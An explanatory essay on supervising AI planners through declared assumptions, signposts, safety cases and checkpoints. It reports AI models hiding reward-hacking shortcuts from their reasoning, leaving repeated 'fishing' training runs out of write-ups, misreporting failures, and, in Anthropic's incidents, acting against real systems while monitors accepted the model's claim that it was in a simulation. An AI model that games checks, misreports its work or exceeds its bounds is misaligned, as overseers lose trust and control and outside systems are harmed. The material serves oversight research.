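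An agent might copy a company's records to a new database and then delete the old ones, using a deletion tool whose precondition is that a backup exists. The *Soteria* (2026) system would examine the whole plan in advance and try to prove that every use of a tool meets that tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the company's rules. It would reject a plan if any branch allowed the agent to delete records without a backup. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a simpler checklist for the same purpose, which catches errors such as using information before collecting it but does not provide a proof.

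An approved plan may still fail if someone moves the backup after approval. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) therefore rechecks the preconditions at the time of each action. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (2026) has the agent keep an ordered record of its goals. When the agent takes up a goal, fails at something or notices an important change, it checks whether the goal still serves the final aim and is currently feasible. Depending on the results, it can add a goal, drop one, try again or return to the larger goal above it. This is closer to RAND's approach than checking only the next action, because a failed assumption can change the plan itself.

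Another approach is to have a second program check the plan's assumptions. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a planner sets the goals and an actor carries them out. The actor must describe the situation from its own observations, not copy the planner's description just to agree. If a premise of the planner's goal looks false, the actor reports the evidence and asks the planner to reconsider, but it may carry on if the disagreement doesn't affect the next useful action. The two could still misread the situation in the same way, particularly if they use the same language model.

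*SAGE* (2026) uses about 250 lines of hand-written rules, not a language model, to decide whether a simulated household robot may take an action. For example, the robot must find an object before it can open it or turn it on. Each new domain needs new rules, and *SAGE* describes writing them as mechanical. That is fair for software that already lists every available action and its requirements, but few plans outside a computer come with such a list.

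Most of these checks are meant to catch mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a way to check computer commands and file edits before they take effect. It explicitly assumes an agent that is "buggy or hallucinating", not one that tries to get around the check. Whether a language model reports its assumptions truthfully is a separate question.

The checks also cover a narrower range of assumptions than RAND's method does. A precondition is usually a fact about the present that the agent can often look up. For example, the agent can confirm that a backup exists, but no tool can confirm that the company will still be able to read it in ten years.

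### When the model of the world is wrong

All the formal guarantees depend on a correct model of the domain. The model has to include every fact that matters, the preconditions and effects of each action, and what the sensors would show in each state. If the ward door were glass and the robot's sensor could not detect glass, a closed door would give the same reading as an open one. The careful delivery plan would then be unsafe in the hospital even though it was safe according to the model.

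The same limit applies when a program proves that a task is impossible. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* can certify that no permitted sequence of actions will complete a request, but the result holds only within its model. If a tool could supply a missing piece of information but its description omits this ability, the system will not take it into account.

A proof still has an advantage over RAND's method, which cannot show that a list of assumptions is complete. Proving a plan safe does give a complete list within the model, because the proof would fail if it needed any other assumption. Ruchkin and colleagues also point out that nobody has to list all the possible hazards. A monitor that checks whether the door is open will detect a closed door whether it is locked, jammed or blocked by a bed. However, the proof cannot establish that the model fits the world.

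A monitor can sometimes detect that its own assumptions do not hold. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) describe such a monitor in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*. It has four possible results: the requirement is satisfied, the requirement is violated, it is too early to tell, or the observations are "out-of-model", meaning that they contradict the monitor's assumptions.

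Suppose a machine must not overheat in its first 20 minutes, and the monitor assumes that a successful cooling test rules out overheating for the next 10 minutes. After successful tests at the start and at minute 10, the monitor can report that the requirement is satisfied, 10 minutes early and without measuring the temperature. If the machine then overheats, a monitor with a thermometer will detect that the assumption was wrong, but one without a thermometer will observe nothing that contradicts it, and its report will stay wrong. An assumption that replaces a measurement can therefore also prevent the monitor from detecting that the assumption is false.

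Robots can recover from some violations of their assumptions, but only if someone has already written those assumptions into their specifications. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe robots that detect when their surroundings break an assumption, relax that assumption, and work out which new skills would make the task possible again.

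In an open-ended setting, nobody can write down everything that matters. An AI planner working for the invented town could prove that it will never order the desalination plant before the town has a site and a permit, because those rules are few and exact. It could also prove that the town will have enough water if the river stays above 90 units and the pipes leak no more than they do now. But a neighbouring country might build a dam upstream, and the planner can include a signpost for that only if a person or an AI has thought of it.

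## Whether an AI planner's list of assumptions can be complete and truthful

An overseer who supervises an AI planner by monitoring its assumptions depends on a list that the planner mostly writes itself. The planner may not know that its plan rests on an assumption, may leave out one it knows about, or may list one with a signpost that will not reveal when the assumption fails. All three could happen if an AI system drew up the invented town's water plan.

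The plan relies on the engineers' rule that the reservoir can supply the town through dry years as long as the river's average flow stays above 90 units. The rule holds only if dry years do not come in long runs. Four years at 70 units followed by six at 110 would average 94, but the reservoir could be empty before the wet years began. If the planner copied the rule without thinking about long runs of dry years, its list will omit the assumption that they won't occur, which RAND would call an unrecognised assumption.

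Suppose the planner, while collecting data, finds that the farms upstream have applied to take another 12 units a year, which would lower the average to 88. It notes this in its working, judges that the application will probably fail, and leaves it off the list it gives the council. In RAND's terms the planner has suppressed an assumption, though it might only have been keeping the list short.

In the remaining case, the planner does declare that the farms will take no more water, but it proposes to watch a gauge in the hills, upstream of the farms' pumps. That gauge would give the same reading however much water the farms took. Such a signpost is *blind*, like the hospital robot's wheel counter, which read 20 metres whether the ward door was open or closed.

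An AI planner's list of assumptions can be incomplete because the planner overlooked something, even if it is honest, or because it left out something it had identified. A signpost that cannot detect when its assumption fails may be the hardest problem for the council to notice, because the list looks complete and the readings keep arriving.

### What language models notice

Language models often accept a false premise that they could have caught. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) compared how often 15 models criticised a faulty premise unprompted with how often they did so when asked to look for one. The gap was large across model families. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, criticised the premise unprompted only 4.0 per cent of the time. These models are now old, but the result supports an easy first step for an overseer, which is to ask the planner explicitly for its assumptions.

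Agents can also carry on when they lack essential information. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of an agent's task with "xxxx" and left only the record of earlier actions and their results. The agent could ask what the task was or take another action. Some agents acted anyway. Some of their responses noted that the task was missing and others did not mention it, a difference that would not be visible from the actions alone.

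In a more realistic test, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) removed part of the instructions for simulated office work and gave three models a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran through 100 sessions.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked at all | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
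| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The right figure may be below 100 per cent, because an agent can sometimes succeed despite a gap. But if a plan's early steps are hard to undo, waiting until halfway through the work to ask a first question would be too late.

*LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for that test, found that being able to ask the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate on software repairs by 22 percentage points, to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 per cent without asking and did no better when it could ask. On office work, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of trials but gained the most per question. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it understands what it is missing, and the length of a list of assumptions is probably a poor measure too.

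Agents also do not reliably check facts they could look up. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model of the domain. The agents took far more actions that changed the world than actions that inspected it, and most failed attempts ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold.

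### Naming what a conclusion depends on

A planner that lists its load-bearing assumptions has to identify what its conclusions depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict this. It defines a *crux* as a question that separate runs of a model answer differently, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. A model made nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, and about 30 for each of 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A model that had not seen the forecasts predicted the questions on which they would differ. The researchers then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements.

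They pooled up to 25 questions from each source, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For the basketball games, 13.4 per cent of groups contained both, compared with the 39.2 per cent expected if the predicted and actual cruxes had been random samples from a single pool. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. The predicted cruxes therefore tended to differ from the actual ones. Before one game, the model listed free throws as possibly decisive, while the forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match. Asking for more specific questions did not raise the overlap.

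These results have some limits. Most of the models were small, and the one that predicted the cruxes for Metaculus was not given the web pages used for the forecasts. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mostly minor ones. Finally, the results cover only forecasts of single events. They don't show how to find the cruxes of a plan, which has no single probability that could differ between two runs.

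Models also have trouble recognising an approaching failure. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could monitor records of other models' training and warn of failures, such as a sudden and permanent loss of performance, using 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. At a false-alarm rate of about one in five healthy runs, the models caught between 22 and 36 per cent of the failures. An alarm that went off at random in a fifth of runs would catch about 20 per cent at best. Adding assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 to a purely statistical monitor did not measurably change its accuracy.

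Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an unrecognised assumption that spoiled a result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. It had assumed that the limit was high enough, although its results contained evidence against this.

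*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November test met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Both weaknesses would harm a list of assumptions. RAND's analysts found many assumptions by comparing a plan with an alternative, and a planner that stops at its first attempt doesn't make that comparison. A planner that cannot tell key findings from minor ones will probably also have trouble telling load-bearing assumptions from harmless ones. This evidence is indirect, because Epoch did not ask the models for their assumptions.

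### Stated reasons and real ones

Even a planner that has noticed an assumption may not report it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out things that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A hint is a small thing and the models are no longer current, but the method is good because it compares what a model writes with what demonstrably changed its answer.

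Training can make the mismatch worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end.

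Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. Someone counting only those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

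According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The comparison makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the silence. It was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

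A model can also write something down in its working and leave it out of its report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by luck. Their working shows that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

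The write-ups rested on the assumption that the improvement came from the new method, though the models had noted a strong reason to doubt this. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent. The effect on an overseer is much the same in each case, because the document they would normally read left out that reason, which was the most important fact.

Developers have begun to train models to report their own failings. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several attempts. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce a model's reward. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. In another experiment, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. *Split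 Personality Training* instead trains an add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model does its main work, so training it cannot change how the model does that work.

These results are encouraging for the problem of suppressed assumptions. After writing its plan, a planner could declare its assumptions separately and be rewarded for that declaration's accuracy alone. But a model can confess only what it can tell it did wrong. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have confessed to setting its limit too low while it believed it had made a discovery.

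### Drawing the list from the plan

RAND drew the Army's unstated assumptions from documents and interviews rather than relying on the Army to list them. Dewar and colleagues also recommend looking at speeches, testimony and earlier studies, and listening to what people say in meetings. An AI planner leaves a much better record than an army staff does, because the overseer can often obtain every search, calculation, draft and tool call, and another model can read all of it.

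This is a good way to find suppressed assumptions. The farms' application would be in the town planner's search results even if it was not on the list, just as Owen and Bye found the repeated training runs in the models' working. Some evidence suggests it also helps find unrecognised assumptions. When Reber and colleagues extracted cruxes from a single finished forecast, the overlap for the basketball games was within 6.4 points of the random-sample figure, compared with about 27 points for cruxes named in advance. Assumptions are evidently easier to find after the planning is done, as RAND thought. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a program that extracted implicit assumptions from a model's reasoning and planned around them did better at simulated household tasks than methods that relied on more communication between agents. This suggests that the extracted assumptions were useful,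 but doesn't show that they were complete.

However, the record becomes less informative if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its working, as Google did by accident. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies another problem, agents that declare one plan and then carry out another. A list of assumptions drawn from the declared plan would not cover what such an agent does. Revising a plan can also make the list outdated, because planning itself creates assumptions, as Dewar pointed out in 2002. In his example, a company answers a rival's cheaper factory with a novel factory of its own, and now depends on new equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable. An AI agent may revise its plan many times a day, so somebody has to draw up the list again after each significant change.

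The council can also run RAND's negation test on the AI planner itself, by giving it the opposite of an assumption and seeing what plan it produces, much as Chen and colleagues added hints and watched the answers. Plans vary from run to run, so the council needs several runs with and without the change. Suppose the planner orders the desalination plant before year 6 in 3 of 20 ordinary runs, but in 16 of 20 when told that the farms' application will succeed. The plan then depends heavily on the application, whatever assumptions the planner declared. The test doesn't rely on the planner's account of itself, but the council can only test assumptions that someone has thought of, and it might not occur to anyone to test for long runs of dry years.

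### Comparing independent lists

Another remedy is to have several models or people list the assumptions separately. Simply asking another model in advance does not seem to help much. Reber and colleagues tried three models in each role, and every combination fell short of the random-sample figure. A model predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts at most slightly better than the cruxes of another model's forecasts.

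Comparing many finished runs worked better. Comparing five of the nine forecasts of a basketball game revealed 61 per cent of the distinct cruxes found by comparing all nine, and comparing seven revealed 83 per cent. The total was still growing at nine, so nine runs were not enough to find them all. The council could ask the planner to draw up the water plan 20 times from the same data and look for where the plans differ.

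The method has a serious gap because it looks for disagreement between runs and so misses any assumption they all make. Twenty runs of one model may share assumptions, much as members of an organisation might if they all had the same education. Reber and colleagues make the gap explicit in an example about an airline's possible bankruptcy, where a belief about its cash that all the forecasts shared would not count as a crux. For RAND's purposes, that belief could be the most important one on the list because nobody questions it.

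A shared blind spot also makes the lists look more complete than they are. Suppose the water plan has 30 load-bearing assumptions, six of which no current model would notice, and that each model independently finds three-quarters of the other 24. Two models each list 18, with 13.5 in common on average. The usual estimate of the total, from the size of the overlap, is:

18 × 18 / 13.5 = 24

The estimate leaves out the six assumptions that no model can detect. Adding a third or a tenth model would only make the council more confident in the figure of 24.

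People who know the river may notice some of the six, and a farmer would certainly know about the farms' application. Experiments with premortems suggest that people overlook assumptions too, so it matters whether they and the model overlook different ones. There seems to be little direct evidence on this from people and models working on the same plan.

When the lists are combined, the planner should not decide which of the outsiders' additions to keep, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A second model that criticises the planner's work as it goes may add little. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents with a critic did no better than agents that only alternated between reasoning and acting.

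### Signposts outside the planner's influence

An independent signpost protects the overseer from a planner that misreports how things are going. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives some idea of how many conditions in software can be checked independently. Its workflows contained 1,460 declared conditions, for example that an agent has written the right content to a particular file. A program could check 1,302 of them, or 89 per cent, by formal proof or with an outside tool. The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for instance on whether there was enough evidence that a repair was comprehensive.

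The town's share would probably be lower, because many of its assumptions concern people and the distant future. The overseer may also care most about the conditions that need judgement. For example, knowing that a repair works is more useful than knowing that the agent saved the file.

A planner can influence a signpost without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose the AI also operates the town's reservoir, and the only gauge is below the dam. Every release of water raises the reading, so good management would keep the gauge above its trigger until the reservoir was nearly empty. The council would do better to have another body maintain and read a gauge where the river enters the reservoir.

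An independent signpost can still be blind to the failure of its assumption. The gauge in the hills could belong to a national agency with an excellent record and would still show nothing about the farms. To find blind signposts, the council can ask what each one would show if its assumption had already failed, and reject any that would give the same reading as before. Albore and Bertoli's planner made this kind of comparison automatically for small, fully described worlds. For the town, an engineer could do it in an afternoon with a map and a simple model of the river. But signposts, however independent, do not cover assumptions that are missing from the list.

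### Scoring past declarations

An overseer who cannot judge a list in advance can still keep a record of how earlier lists turned out. The closest thing to a trial of this is a benchmark by Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and had eight models each name one intermediate question per market whose answer would come within a given 30-day period. They then measured how far the market's probability moved when the answer arrived. If it moved from p to q, the score in bits was:

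q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A question that completely settled an even bet would score 1 bit. The best model averaged 0.016 bits, about the same as moving an even bet from 50 to 57 per cent. Measuring the market's movement around a randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50 to 55 per cent. So the models mostly chose signposts that provided little information. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90 across the eight models), and the strongest models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) are no longer the best available, so current models may well do better.

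Dai and colleagues gave a score of zero to any question too vague to answer, so that a model could not gain by being vague. They also found that questions from the higher-scoring models helped other forecasters predict the final outcomes, which suggests that the score measures something useful. A council could score a planner's signposts similarly, by recording how much each reading changed an independent engineer's estimate of how likely the assumption was to hold.

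Missing assumptions need a different score. Each time a plan has to change, the overseer checks whether the assumption that failed was on the list. This catches both unrecognised and suppressed assumptions, and the overseer does not have to tell them apart, but it takes many failures to give a reliable result. Suppose a planner leaves out one in five of the assumptions that later fail. The chance that its list includes all of the first five to fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The chance that the list includes every failed assumption does not drop below 5 per cent until the 14th failure.

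For software tasks that last a day, an overseer could collect 14 failures in a week or two. A town would need decades, and would replace the planner many times before then. The council could use the planner's record on short tasks instead, but a model that reliably mentions a missing backup may still overlook runs of dry years. Developers could also test planners on old water plans whose outcomes are known, provided the models had not learned those outcomes in training.

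Training planners on a score changes their behaviour. If the planner gains points for every failure it listed, it will do best by listing everything, so the score has to deduct points for each entry. Rewarding short lists or trouble-free plans is more dangerous. If the council tends to reject plans with many declared weaknesses, and developers train the planner to win approval, they will be penalising it for admitting weaknesses, much as Google's stray penalty did. OpenAI's experiments with confessions suggest avoiding this by rewarding the declaration only for its accuracy and judging the plan separately.

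## Whether checkpoints can replace predicting a plan's outcome

If an overseer has an honest and fairly complete list of a plan's assumptions, with a signpost for each, they can set *checkpoints*, moments when somebody reads the signposts and decides whether the plan may continue. A council that cannot predict where a 20-year water plan will lead might still supervise it safely this way. Researchers have made two kinds of proposal that rely more on checks during a plan than on a prediction at the start, but only one kind requires declared assumptions.

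### Open agencies and dynamic safety cases

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes an "open agency" in which several AI models propose different plans, others compare and criticise them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors watch the results, and the planners revise the plan in response. Drexler rejects the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that plans privately and then acts on its plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, people choose among the proposed plans with advice from AI.

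Drexler's scheme would make planners' assumptions easier to find, though he does not ask planners to list them. Planners must write out each plan so that other systems can carry it out, and he considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The overseer also gets several plans for the same goal. If one water plan orders a desalination plant in year 3 and another waits until year 9, an analyst can ask what each planner expects of the river.

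Safety engineers do ask for assumptions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its assumptions may stop being true once the system is in service, so *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, by Denney, Pai and Habli, proposes a version that engineers keep up to date. The aim, according to *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, is to re-examine the designers' safety assumptions while the system is running.

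Engineers call the signposts for a safety case *safety performance indicators*. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the term to UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Each indicator belongs to one claim in the safety case and has a threshold, and a reading beyond the threshold means the claim is false. Some give early warning, such as how often a car's software rejects its own camera readings. Others, such as the accident rate, record harm that has already happened. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) says the indicators are meant to assess whether the assumptions behind the safety case hold.

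*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems that act physically, comes closest to RAND's method. It recommends that designers state, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it is updated, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for dealing with the condition. RAND's five steps do not include a deadline or a named authority.

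So far there is more theory than practice. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications remain scarce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) links safety claims to live measurements for a government AI system that evaluates contract bids, but lists doing this on a larger scale as an unsolved problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for research on when and how developers of the most advanced AI models should update a safety case after a model's release.

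That question was still open in April 2026, when *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In it, the laboratory argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked certain abilities. The laboratory was working to add some of those abilities because they make an AI product more useful. The reviewers concluded that the safety case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

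### The argument for checkpoints

The argument that checkpoints can replace prediction has five premises:

1. The plan depends on a few assumptions that someone can state.
2. Watching those assumptions is easier than predicting how the whole plan will turn out.
3. When an assumption fails, the failure shows before the harm is irreversible.
4. The overseer can understand the sign, and can stop or change the plan in time.
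5. If the assumptions hold, the result is acceptable.

If all five premises are true of a plan, an overseer who cannot predict its outcome can still supervise it safely. Each premise may be true of some plans and false of others, so the overseer can use the list to decide which plans to accept.

### Whether someone can state the assumptions

Even a planner who leaves nothing out may be unable to produce a short list of assumptions to check. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a safety case as a web of requirements, arguments and evidence in which one change can force many others. An intricate plan is likely to be similar, with hundreds of assumptions that matter mainly because of how they affect one another.

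A stated assumption may also be poorly supported. DeepMind's safety case rested partly on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers found counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

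This example partly supports the premise, since outsiders could test the claim only because DeepMind had written it down and published it. But six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a single argument about a single model, and an AI planner might revise its plan many times in that period.

The best reply is that the council can refuse any plan whose planner cannot give a manageable list of assumptions, and can approve the rest one stage at a time. Drexler's small steps with fixed budgets serve this purpose. The assumptions behind a year of pipe repairs are few and easy to state, even if those behind the next 20 years are not. However, a sound first stage can still commit the town to a bad second one, so the council also needs to know which later choices each stage rules out.

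### Whether watching is easier than predicting

The town only has to read a gauge to use a checkpoint, whereas it would have to forecast rainfall, farming and its own population for 20 years to predict how its plan will turn out. But the reading is useful only because engineers have worked out that the reservoir will be enough as long as the river averages more than 90 units. That is also a prediction, called a *conditional forecast* because it states what will follow if something else happens.

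Checkpoints therefore replace one kind of prediction with another. This works well when the connection between the checkpoint and the outcome is physical and well understood, as between a river and a reservoir, but less well when it depends on people's decisions. In 2014, for example, the Bank of England's unemployment figures were accurate, but its conditional forecast that 7 per cent unemployment would mean little spare capacity was wrong.

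An overseer can check the conditional forecast as well as the reading. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) does this for machines under computer control. Engineers can only find out whether their model matches the real machine by measuring, so a monitor compares each measurement with what the model allows. Similarly, the town's engineers could use each year's flow to calculate how full the reservoir should be. If it was repeatedly emptier than that, they would have reason to doubt their rule about 90 units, even in a year when the river was high. This is still much easier than forecasting the river, so the premise still holds for plans whose crucial connections someone can test along the way.

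### Whether failure shows before the harm

Some failures give no useful warning. A town on a variable river may wait 15 years for a reliable signal, and Knight Capital had less than an hour between the first sign of trouble and a ruinous loss.

Planners can often guard against sudden harm by adding a check immediately before any irreversible step. *Soteria* does this for AI agents and also examines their plans in advance. When an agent proposes to use a tool, a monitor adds the proposed action to the record of the agent's past actions and tests the updated record against the rules. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and the agent looks for another branch of the plan. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* applies the same idea to physical machines, where a program can recover from a wrong command by discarding it before the motor receives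 it.

Checkpoints can replace predicting a plan's outcome when the harm can't happen without a step that someone can hold back. They don't work for gradual harm, such as draining an aquifer, because no single day's pumping makes the damage irreversible.

### A false assumption with visible signs

A warning sign can also appear in time without stopping the plan. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on isolated machines. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

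The isolation of the machines was a load-bearing assumption, because Anthropic was running the models without some of their usual safeguards, which is safe only if the models cannot reach anything real. Someone had written the assumption into the instructions to the models. But *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) acknowledged that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had noticed it was false. They could have found out by trying to reach an outside address from each machine before the test began.

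Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It found three within two days of starting its review, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, turned up later. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic was most concerned by the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published a harmful software package at about the 1,400th. The runs in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so if Mythos 5 worked at a steady pace, it reached the internet at least seven hours before it published the package. The failure was visible before most of the harm, but nobody understood the sign and acted on it.

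The model itself was in the best position to notice that the system was real. Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that judgement in its written reasoning after only about 1 per cent of its actions. After 72 per cent, it described the results as part of a simulation, and after the rest it ignored the question. When automatic security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

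Anthropic then restarted the run from earlier points with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 per cent. When the model was told flatly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it never used the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

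Timing also mattered. A reminder of which systems were within bounds stopped the model in 90 per cent of runs when it came last, but in only 40 per cent when the model took three more steps after it. An agent well into a plan is evidently poor at monitoring that plan's assumptions. If an overseer does rely on the agent for this, the warning needs to be unambiguous and arrive just before the decision.

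A separate monitor is an improvement only if its assessment is independent of the agent's. Anthropic tested monitors that review an agent's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. They caught the other two incidents in the test. Anthropic's own first reading had a similar problem. In July it reported that Claude had believed its targets were simulated, but in September it said it should not have made so strong a claim based on Claude's stated beliefs.

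Drexler's separation of planning, acting and monitoring should therefore also require that the monitor see the evidence without the agent's explanation of it, because the copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results did much better than the one doing the work. An overseer would still want to know how often such a monitor mistakes a simulation for reality. Security exercises deliberately include realistic details, and people would soon ignore a monitor that raised the alarm at every exercise.

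A simpler remedy for cases like this one is a safeguard that works without anyone understanding what is happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that detecting a hazard may achieve little if nobody has the authority to intervene, but adds that enforced permissions can stop some harmful actions without anyone recognising each one. If a test shuts down automatically on any outside connection, nobody has to judge whether the connection is real. A false alarm would do little harm, because the company could run the test again. Anthropic's new monitors also catch the behaviour reliably and can block actions during a run.

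Few plans are as easy to stop as a computer test. A council that switched off its water supply at every odd reading would do more harm than it prevented, and several organisations have failed to act on clear warnings even when they had time. The incidents are also an extreme case, since Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The premise that the overseer can understand the sign and respond is most plausible when the sign is simple, the monitor is independent, and stopping is easy and does little harm.

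### When the plan succeeds and the result is bad

A plan can do harm even when all its assumptions hold. Overseers use signposts to detect when load-bearing assumptions fail, so signposts show whether the plan is failing to achieve its aim, but not whether achieving it would be harmful.

Suppose an AI planner proposes that the invented town drill deep wells and pump 15 units of groundwater a year. With the wells, the town can manage on an average river flow of 75 units instead of 90, and it no longer needs a desalination plant. The plan's main assumptions are that the river will average at least 75 units and that the wells will supply 15. Both have good signposts, a river gauge for the first and the water level in the wells for the second.

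A neighbouring town takes all its water, 12 units a year, from the same underground store through shallower wells. Rain adds 20 units a year and the first town takes 15, so the store loses 7 units a year. If it holds 70 units above the bottom of the neighbour's wells, those wells start to fail after ten years. From then on, the neighbour can pump only the 5 units a year that the first town leaves, less than half of what it needs.

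The first town's plan works as designed, and its deeper wells deliver 15 units every year. The water level in them falls for ten years, then levels off because the neighbour can no longer pump as much. The council's signpost therefore stops getting worse at about the time the neighbour's shortage begins, and that shortage keeps the plan's assumption true.

RAND's negation test would not reveal the problem. The assumption would be that the neighbour will still have enough water. Its failure would not require the planners to change anything, because their own town would still be well supplied, so they would drop it from the list as not load-bearing. They would keep it only if the neighbour could disrupt the plan, for example by persuading a court to stop the pumping. The method may therefore overlook harm to the people least able to interfere with the plan.

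From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that feed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Cotton production grew, but the sea lost most of its water and the fishing industry around it collapsed. Some Soviet experts had expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth it. A signpost based only on the cotton harvest would have indicated success for years while the sea was shrinking.

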